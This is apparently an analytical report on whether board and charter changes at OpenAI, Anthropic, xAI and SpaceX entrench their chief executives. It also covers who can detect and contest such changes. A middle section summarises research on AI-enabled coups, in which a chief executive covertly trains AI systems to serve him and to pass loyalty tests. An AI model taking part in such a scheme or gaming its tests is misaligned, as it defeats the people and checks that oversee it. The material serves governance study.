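The answers about gains, losses, reversibility and replacement show whether a change entrenches anyone, because entrenchment depends only on the change's effects. Disputes, secrecy and repetition are evidence of what the leaders intended. Effects and intentions can differ, since a company may entrench its chief executive by accident, or a chief executive may try to escape oversight and fail.

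Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake, because one answer can be decisive. A chief executive who gained the sole right to remove himself would be entrenched even if the company announced the change openly, no dispute came before it and a regulator approved it.

### Eight changes compared

The table omits the question about successive changes because it concerns a company's whole record. For the two changes that strengthened oversight, a "yes" in the "Can others undo it?" column is a drawback, because someone could remove the new safeguard.

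| Change | Who gained | What overseers lost | Can others undo it? | After a dispute? | Disclosed and agreed? | Equal replacement? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: three directors leave, November 2023 | Altman, in part | The directors who dismissed him | Yes, a new board could dismiss him | Yes | Disclosed; they agreed under pressure | Partly | Leans toward entrenchment |
| OpenAI: independent safety committee, September 2024 | Outside directors | Nothing | Yes, the full board could | No | Yes | Not needed | Stronger oversight |
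| OpenAI: recapitalization, October 2025 | Mostly shareholders | The mission's priority outside safety; direct management | Not without shareholders | Indirectly | Yes, on regulators' conditions | Partly | Weaker oversight, little personal entrenchment |
| OpenAI: two-thirds vote to dismiss the chief executive, October 2025 | Altman | Dismissal by simple majority | Yes, by replacing directors | Two years after his dismissal | Little publicity; agreement unknown | None known | Mild entrenchment |
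| Anthropic: trust's fourth seat, February 2026 | The trust | Nothing | Yes, founders and employees together | No | Yes, a majority was planned from 2023 | Not needed | Stronger oversight |
| Anthropic: founders' votes and new override, November 2026 | Seven founders | Some protection from the founders | Not while three founders remain | None known | Disclosed; the trust's view is unknown | Partly | Partial entrenchment |
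| xAI: end of benefit status, by May 2024 | Musk, slightly | Outside assessment and public reports | No | None known | No | No | Weaker oversight, little entrenchment |
| SpaceX: only Class B holders can remove Musk, June 2026 | Musk | The directors' power to dismiss him | No | None known | Disclosed; pension officials objected | No | Clear entrenchment |

### The difficult verdicts

OpenAI's recapitalization is the hardest to classify. Shareholders, rather than Altman, gained most of what the nonprofit lost. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general also barred directors who are not independent, including Altman, from OpenAI Group's audit, compensation and nominating committees. A chief executive seeking personal control is unlikely to have wanted that restriction.

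But he didn't ask for it. Regulators obtained these terms after OpenAI had proposed a much weaker structure, and the coalition argues that by proposing it, OpenAI was in effect claiming that the safeguards were unnecessary. An abandoned plan cannot entrench anyone, but it is evidence of which safeguards a company's leaders were willing to remove. It is weaker evidence that they wanted the power for themselves, since the 2024 plan would have given most of it to shareholders.

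Even the nonprofit's surviving right to appoint directors can be interpreted in two ways. Not For Private Gain quotes the Financial Times as reporting that companies commonly use such rights to "entrench the power of founders." That is possible here because so many directors sit on both boards. But Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, sees a different danger in the overlap. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker. Directors swayed by profits would oversee safety badly, but they would not necessarily entrench the chief executive, since they might still fire one who lost money.

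The two-thirds rule for dismissing Altman did not at first raise the threshold, though it looks like the clearest case of entrenchment at OpenAI. In October 2025 it required four votes, which was also a simple majority of OpenAI Group's seven directors. The appointments of 2026 raised the requirement to six votes, one more than the five needed for a simple majority, but this gap may not have been planned.

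The rule also has a legitimate purpose, since it keeps Altman from voting on his own dismissal and might prevent another removal as hurried as the one in 2023. But a notice period, or a right for the chief executive to answer the complaints, would have prevented a hurried removal without raising the threshold. When a company chooses a version of a reform that also protects its leader over an available version that doesn't, that choice is some evidence of entrenchment.

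No rule changed when OpenAI's directors left in 2023, so the new board had the same legal powers as the old one. The argument that this was entrenchment relies on the dispute behind the departures and its effect on later directors, who know what happened to the people who last tried to dismiss Altman. The old directors' consent is weak evidence against entrenchment because they gave it under the threat of mass resignations.

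Anthropic's founders have the strongest business reason for wanting extra votes. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company is likely to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Founders who could lose a shareholder vote at any annual meeting would find it harder to delay a profitable model. But the same votes give them half of the override against the trust.

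A less prominent rule more directly affects whether the trust can remove Anthropic's chief executive. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news story relaying TechCrunch's reporting, describes one of the trust's four board seats as "designated." If the trust wants to fill that seat, or to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee.

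If the designated director refused to vote to dismiss the chief executive, the trust would probably be one vote short, and people who work for the chief executive could end up deciding whether the trust may replace that director. The committee has no final veto, and someone should arguably be able to question a choice made by a handful of unelected trustees, but independent directors could do that. OpenAI's regulators kept executives off the equivalent committee, and by the same standard Anthropic's arrangement points toward entrenchment.

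The changes at SpaceX clearly point to entrenchment, but the public lost little because Musk already controlled the company.

### Do the changes run the same way?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, gave 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, the example of Venezuela to show why sequences of changes matter. The country had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez came to power with a mandate for reform. Over the next 10 to 20 years, nearly all its checks and balances disappeared. An observer who judged each reform by itself might have accepted many of them.

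A weakness of the example is that everyone knows how it ended. Many governments and companies remove one check and stop there. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about 80,000 Hours' work on the subject, leaves open whether it is better to intervene early, when a seizure of power looks like gradual erosion, or late, when its purpose is clearer.

At OpenAI, two kinds of authority have shifted in opposite directions, so a single overall judgment would be misleading. Authority over releases has moved away from Altman since 2024, first when he left the safety committee and then when the committee's powers were written into an agreement with California. But authority over his own job has moved toward him, through the replacement of the 2023 directors and the rule on dismissal.

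Anthropic's record is mixed as well. loops notes that earlier versions of its charter required either 61% of the directors or the investor-elected director to approve certain decisions. The trust's four of seven seats come to 57%, so its directors could not have met that threshold alone. By September 2026 the charter no longer contained the rule, which helped the trust, although a private agreement with investors probably preserved some of their director's powers. Two months later the founders got their votes. xAI's changes all favored Musk, but there were few of them and he had little left to gain.

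### An innocent explanation for less independent boards

Companies may have a reason to weaken their boards that involves no bad faith at all. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who needs advice and a board that both advises and supervises. Telling the directors more gets the chief executive better advice, but also gives them more material for a dismissal. The argument then runs as follows:

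1. AI gives the chief executive a private adviser, which partly replaces the board's advice.
2. The chief executive has less reason to share information with the directors.
3. The company makes the board less independent, so that sharing information becomes less risky for the chief executive.
4. The directors learn more but supervise less, and the chief executive becomes harder to dislodge.

The company in this model entrenches its leader because a friendly board with some information is better than a strict board with none. This explanation might fit AI developers better than most companies, since their executives get access to the newest systems before anyone else. It also resembles OpenAI's argument for overlapping directors, and the 2023 board's ignorance of the ChatGPT launch shows that boards do go uninformed in practice.

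Ferreira and Li also predict that the chief executive's pay will fall, because a lower risk of dismissal requires less compensation. Coles and colleagues instead found higher pay at companies where more directors had joined under the current chief executive. Pay could therefore help to distinguish an efficient bargain from entrenchment, but it would be of little use at an AI developer whose founders own billions of dollars of stock.

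Another of their results weakens the excuse. Some of the harm to oversight goes away if the board uses AI too, and an AI developer is especially able to give its directors good AI. A company that wanted informed directors could give them their own analysts and AI systems, as well as observers at the company's meetings, before it gave up their independence.

### How much should one change alter an observer's opinion?

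Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. An observer starts with some odds that a company's leaders are deliberately trying to escape oversight, then multiplies them by a ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the change if they are trying to escape ÷ probability of the change if they are not)

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose leaders at 10 of every 100 companies are trying to escape oversight, so the odds are 1 to 9.

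| Invented observation | Probability if leaders are escaping oversight | Probability at an honest company | Ratio | Probability of escape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company appoints financiers to its board before a listing | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 13% |
| It ends the safety committee's halt authority a month after the committee used it | 20% | 1% | 20 | 69% |
| It leaves the committee's halt authority alone | 80% | 99% | 0.81 | 8% |

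A change is stronger evidence of entrenchment the rarer it is at honest companies compared with companies trying to escape oversight. The appointments are common at both, so they raise the observer's estimate of entrenchment only from 10% to 13%. Attacking the safety committee raises it to 69% because honest companies do this much more rarely, even though most leaders who want to escape oversight never do anything so blatant.

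Ritter's figures help estimate how common a change is among companies that aren't trying to entrench their leaders. Multiple classes of shares have become common at newly listed companies, so extra votes for founders are weak evidence of entrenchment on their own. A rule that only a chief executive's own class of shares can remove him is far more unusual, so it is stronger evidence. There is no good figure for the rule on dismissing OpenAI's chief executive, because neither of the standard entrenchment indices counts such rules.

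Multiplying likelihood ratios quickly gives wrong answers when changes are related. Suppose a company going public gives its founders extra votes, puts an executive on its nominating committee and makes shareholder meetings harder to call. Each change, taken alone, is three times as likely at a company escaping oversight as at one making routine changes (60% against 20%). Multiplying the three ratios gives 27, which raises the probability that the company is escaping oversight from 10% to 75%.

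But the same lawyers may have drafted all three changes as a package. If the three always occur together, an observer who has seen one learns nothing from the other two, and the probability is 25%. A middle case is more realistic. Suppose that, after any one change has appeared, each further change follows 90% of the time at a company escaping oversight and 75% of the time at an honest one. Each further change then multiplies the ratio by only 1.2. The combined ratio is 3 × 1.2 × 1.2, or 4.32, which gives a probability of 32%.

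Anthropic's founder votes and its new override came with the same public offering, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The same is true of OpenAI's recapitalization and its new rule on dismissals, both from October 2025. The November 2023 departures are more independent, but not fully, because the directors who arrived afterwards made the later decisions.

### False alarms and missed cases

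With these invented numbers, an observer who suspected every company that appointed financiers would catch 8 of the 10 companies escaping oversight, but would also wrongly suspect 54 of the 90 honest ones. An observer who waited for an attack on a safety committee would suspect about three companies and be right about two of them, but would miss the other eight that were escaping oversight.

How likely entrenchment must be before an observer acts depends on the action. A 13% chance of entrenchment is enough to justify asking a company to publish its bylaws, since an honest company loses little by doing so. It is far too low to justify a lawsuit or a public accusation, which could also discourage other companies from setting up oversight bodies.

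The reduction of the Anthropic trust's holding to a single share looked like entrenchment but was not. xAI's quiet loss of its benefit status was a case of entrenchment that was missed. Studying changes also cannot identify founders who had full control from the start.

### Company leaders and AI-enabled seizures of power

Some researchers worry that a chief executive could use AI to take over a government or a large part of the economy, which would be much worse than staying too long in the job. The best-known version of this argument is a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the premise that nobody can rule alone. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson explains that even dictators need other people to carry out their orders, so they have to share power and compromise. AI that could fully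 replace those people would remove that constraint.

In 2023 OpenAI's dependence on its employees helped the chief executive against the board. The same dependence would restrain a chief executive who lost the staff's support. If AI systems did most of the work, employees would lose that leverage, and restraining a chief executive would depend more on formal oversight.

Davidson compares company leaders with heads of state in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). A company's leaders can use the most capable systems before anyone outside does, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in the company to get the same access. But a president can claim legal authority and act openly. A company that made its AI systems loyal to one person would have to hide it from customers, employees and later investigators, perhaps for years. Davidson thinks this would be very hard with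 AI as unreliable as it was in 2025.

The available estimates are guesses, and the people who made them say so. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* reports that members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI itself does not take over first. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years at about 10%, counting all routes, not only those through companies. He guessed about 2% for a coup resulting from existing political trends without AI.

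This literature covers security inside companies more than it covers their boards. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that executives face weaker constraints than other insiders because they can often override security controls and find a justification for unusual access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system and could begin to pursue their own aims if nobody supervised them. Hadshar comes closest to discussing governance in *Extreme power concentration*, which raises the fear that people in authority might simply remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

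When an interviewer asked Davidson which warning signs to track, he named the gap between the leading AI companies and the rest, how widely they share their best systems, how far governments and armies automate, and who can see how companies use dangerous capabilities. He did not mention changes to boards. The idea that such changes raise the risk of a seizure of power is therefore an inference from a general argument about checks on power, and no cases support it.

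OpenAI's founders made the same inference early in the company's history. AI Futures Project quotes an email from the Musk litigation in which Ilya Sutskever objected to creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to."

### If a conspirator leaves the board alone

A leader with bad intentions might never change the company's governance. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, the chief executive relies on an AI system that obeys him and on a few compliant employees. The government later sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but by then the company's AI systems already serve him.

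Changing a charter requires filings, shareholder votes and, at OpenAI, notice to two attorneys general for the most important changes. Conspirators might avoid these steps to protect their secret, and might prefer a respectable board that asks few questions. If they did, board changes would occur mainly at companies where nobody was plotting anything, and watching boards could mislead people.

This is a good reason not to feel reassured by an unchanged board, but a much weaker reason to ignore a board that loses power. In AXRP's interview, Davidson treats the risk of exposure as a major obstacle for a company's leaders, because a new test might reveal a hidden loyalty years later, employees might run their own checks, and the training data leaves records. But somebody must have the power to order the tests, keep the records and act on the results. An employee who found something alarming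 would also need to report it to someone the chief executive could not fire. Whenever an overseer leaves or comes to depend on the chief executive, exposure becomes less likely to stop him.

For this kind of risk, the effect of a change matters more than the motive behind it, because the leader may not be plotting when the change happens. The fictional chief executive decides to act only when he sees superintelligence coming and fears that the government will push him aside. If a rule adopted years earlier for ordinary reasons made him hard to dismiss, it would help him as much as one he had planned.

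A board can't guard against a covert group unless it can see inside the company. Davidson suggests denying the staff who shape an AI system's behavior access to the testers' code, so that they cannot train the system to pass the tests. AI Futures Project recommends giving even the chief executive only the access the job requires, and having more than one person approve anything sensitive. An oversight body could insist on both measures and ask for a report whenever an executive bypasses them.

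## Who can notice and contest a weakening of oversight?

OpenAI Group's directors knew in October 2025 that dismissing the chief executive now required two-thirds of the nonemployee directors. The public learned of that bylaw in 2026, from an analysis by an expert witness for Elon Musk. Most checks on AI developers have the same problem, because people who are free to object tend to learn of a change late, and those who learn of it early usually work with the leaders who benefit from it.

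### What becomes public, and how late

A Delaware company changes its charter by filing the new text with the state. Anyone can order a copy, but the state doesn't announce the filing, so someone has to check for it. Anthropic amended its charter on September 17, 2026, and loops published a description of the resulting structure 20 days later. Nobody seems to have looked at xAI's Nevada filing for a year.

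Nonprofits also file an annual tax return, Form 990, which the public can inspect. They must list their directors on it and state whether they have significantly changed their governing documents. The return for a calendar year is due the following May, or November with an automatic extension. A charity that rewrote its rules in January 2025 could have waited until November 2026 to disclose the change on the form.

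Listed companies have a much shorter deadline of four business days to report a change to their charter or bylaws, or a director's departure.

| Document | What it shows | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware charter | Share classes, votes, stated purpose | None, but someone must order it |
| Nonprofit's Form 990 | Directors, pay, major changes to the nonprofit's own rules | Up to about 22 months |
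| Prospectus | Main governance terms, with important agreements attached | Until the company offers shares to the public |
| Listed company's Form 8-K | New charter or bylaw terms, directors leaving | Four business days |
| Listed company's proxy statement | Candidates for the board, their independence, matters for a vote | Up to a year |
| Private company's bylaws and shareholder agreements | Who can dismiss the chief executive, who has promised to vote for whom | No general duty to publish |

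The last row contains much of what an outsider would need to detect entrenchment. Before its offering, Anthropic kept its trust agreement, voting agreement and investors' rights agreement private. According to loops, the public charter took its definition of "Founders" from the private voting agreement. OpenAI still hasn't published the contract that sets out its safety committee's approval right.

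Securities regulators can punish a listed company for hiding or misdescribing governance terms that weaken oversight, but they generally can't object to the terms themselves. SpaceX was able to sell its stock after disclosing that only holders of Musk's class of shares could remove him.

### Directors and trustees

Directors usually see a change before it happens, because the board has to propose or approve it. They can vote against it, ask for outside advice or warn a regulator. They can also resign. They would lose their vote, but the resignation may alert others.

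A listed company must disclose more about a director's resignation than a private company must. If the director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. Anthropic was still private when Jay Kreps left its board in May 2026, so loops had to guess at the reason. If an Anthropic director resigned over such a disagreement today, the company would have to explain it within days, whereas OpenAI's directors can still leave without an explanation.

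The disclosure rule covers directors but not the trustees who elect them. An Anthropic trustee who resigned in protest would have to decide whether to explain why, and the company might have no duty to disclose the reason.

### Who can sue to enforce a public benefit purpose

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law limits who can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed, they need 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

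The 2% ownership threshold excludes almost everyone at a very large unlisted company. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft own enough, but the Foundation shares most of its directors with the company, and Microsoft invested to make money.

At Anthropic, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83. Many investment funds, or a group of worried small investors, could afford that. Anthropic's stock market listing therefore made it far easier to sue over the company's mission, and OpenAI's would do the same, although people usually discuss a listing as a threat to a company's mission.

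Such a suit would be hard to win, because Delaware gives directors wide discretion over the balance. A shareholder who wanted to contest entrenchment would probably do better to argue that directors had acted disloyally, for instance by protecting their own jobs. That argument doesn't depend on the public benefit or the 2% rule. But shareholders can ordinarily sue on a company's behalf only over events that happened while they owned shares. People who bought Anthropic stock in the offering did so after the prospectus had disclosed the founders' votes, so they would have a hard time challenging those votes.

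Customers, neighbors and the general public can't sue under section 367 at all.

### Attorneys general

In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can go to court on the public's behalf, and they get advance notice of the most important changes. No other outsider has both such early notice and the power to act on it.

The attorneys general seldom use this kind of power. A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state does not often intervene over a corporate charter, and that when it does, the case usually concerns a nonprofit hospital (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*). Delaware hired outside lawyers and bankers to review OpenAI, but a state can buy expertise for one large transaction more easily than it can watch a company for years. Both attorneys general are also elected,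 and their successors may care less about the issue.

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so charity regulators have no comparable role there. The same goes for xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's charitable obligations, which is an attorney general's job. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit's work into a business and of unjustly enriching themselves. According to Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late*, he sought more than $180 billion in damages, the removal of both men and the reversal of the for-profit conversion.

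Twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Rosie Campbell, filed a brief supporting Musk in April 2025. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig represented them. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI's leaders had used it to recruit people and reassure staff. They said that dropping it would betray those who had joined because of it. The next month, the company abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control, mainly under pressure from the attorneys general.

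The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. The Daily Journal reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared the business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations carried too few specific conditions to create a charitable trust. They also noted that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion.

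After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury therefore did not decide between these arguments. It was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

According to FindLaw, the time limit for suing was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued on August 5, 2024, so the cut-off date for the harm was August 5, 2021, for the first claim and August 5, 2022, for the second. The American Bazaar gives a cut-off of November 14, 2021, for the remaining claim, which accused Microsoft of helping. Musk testified that he understood what was happening only in 2022, when he heard that Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion. The jurors didn't believe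 that his claims had arisen late enough to meet these deadlines.

Limitation periods suit a single, obvious breach better than a gradual change. In August 2021 OpenAI had a capped-profit subsidiary, but the nonprofit still managed it, and ChatGPT didn't exist. A donor who sued then would have had little harm to show, but if the donor waited until the harm was plain, OpenAI could argue that the suit came too late because the warning signs had been there for years.

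Musk's lawsuit was a poor test of whether donors can protect a charity, though. He co-founded OpenAI, knew the company unusually well, and ran a competitor. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor," according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. A more sympathetic donor might have sued earlier, or might never have been able to afford to sue. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit governance.

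Musk and his lawyers said they would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested they would struggle. The appeal would probably concern the deadline, so it might not settle whether the conversion was lawful either.

The lawsuit was more useful as a source of information. It produced Sutskever's testimony, Altman's messages with Microsoft and the analysis of the rule on dismissing the chief executive, none of which had been revealed by any tax return or charter filing. But litigation is a slow way to learn a company's bylaws, and it requires a plaintiff with both a grievance and a great deal of money.

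### What employees notice and resist

Employees see how a company makes decisions in practice. A researcher may know that a safety review took an afternoon, or that managers stopped inviting a skeptic to meetings. Employees are less likely to notice a change in the bylaws, which a few lawyers and directors can make without telling anyone else.

Current staff have acted together in public on a large scale at least twice, but neither action was meant to defend an oversight body. In 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees demanded that the board resign. In July 2026 more than a thousand people at the top AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The staff who publicly opposed OpenAI's conversion in court had already left the company.

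Money is part of the reason. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he believed this would cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later released former employees from such promises. Few people would take that risk to contest a change to a voting threshold, especially one that might never affect a decision.

Loyalty can also keep employees from objecting, even without any threat. Employees who trust a founder will tend to see extra votes for that founder as protection for the mission, and they may be right. At Anthropic, the new share structure also gave employees votes, so the staff best placed to object were among those who gained from it.

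Employees can also lose their jobs, as OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026 will have reminded them. The company fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without details, that he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said the stated reason in her case was that she had opened an executive's email. She had once had access for recruiting work, and said she had asked the IT department to remove it.

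OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct in handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. An internal memo that the company shared with NPR included the sentence "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

The dispute matters for anyone who might report a change in governance, though it did not concern one itself. The three wrote that their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. The dismissals can have that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because the colleagues can't see the grounds either.

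### What whistleblower laws cover

California has protected some AI employees since January 2026, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Its special protections apply to people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company who has the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

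- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people
- the company has broken the act itself

SB 53 doesn't protect employees who report a lawful restructuring that poses no specific danger yet. Suppose a paralegal at a private AI developer is asked to draft a bylaw that lets only the chief executive remove the chief executive. She thinks this is reckless and tells a reporter. SB 53 doesn't protect her, because she doesn't have a safety job, the bylaw is legal, it poses no specific danger yet, and the law doesn't cover disclosures to reporters. A safety researcher who made the same complaint to the attorney general would also be unprotected, because the bylaw would still be legal and pose no specific danger.

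The act does cover governance indirectly. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their internal governance practices. If a framework required a committee to review every major model and managers skipped the review, an employee could report a violation. But the company could lawfully change the framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

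Older laws fill some gaps. California protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of law to the government or a supervisor. This would protect an OpenAI accountant who told the attorney general about a transaction that they reasonably believed misused charitable assets. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, which would cover an Anthropic lawyer who found that the company had misdescribed the trust's powers to investors. Both laws cover only reports of suspected violations, and the most effective forms of entrenchment are usually legal.

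### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators now have some of the access an employee has, but their careers don't depend on the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's September 2026 promise to admit a team whose tasks would include checking "adherence to safety practices and commitments." In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

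The six METR staff now working inside Anthropic can publish without facing a veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). This is a real improvement on an earlier agreement, under which Anthropic could have vetoed the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it did not remove anything.

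Anthropic can still remove confidential details, as the first results show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions had happened and which conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know which conclusions they can't fully check.

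OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to a six-week pilot starting in December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will report which requests the company refused.

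Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which a team of six from the evaluation company will spend four months at OpenAI. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that managers had bypassed the safety committee and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo couldn't publish the claim without establishing it independently. It could still say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

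Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's. Transluce agrees at least on the facts, saying that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Governance is mostly outside these assignments. At OpenAI, the evaluators will study whether models deceive people, undermine safeguards or hide their reasoning, but they have not been asked to check who can dismiss the chief executive. METR's assignment at Anthropic comes closer to covering governance, because a promise that a particular body will review a model is arguably a safety commitment. METR could reasonably check whether the review took place, though probably not whether the founders should have half of the votes.

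The evaluators may still help an oversight body that already exists. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes about access directly to the committee. Members can then compare what Transluce reports with what managers tell them.

Gyges rejects this approach as a check on Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about revocation is the strongest, because it applies to every evaluator that a company admits voluntarily. If an evaluator found that the chief executive was escaping oversight, the chief executive could ask the evaluator to leave. The company would have a reason to avoid this, since the expulsion would be hard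 to hide, but a law guaranteeing access would be a better protection than the fear of bad publicity.
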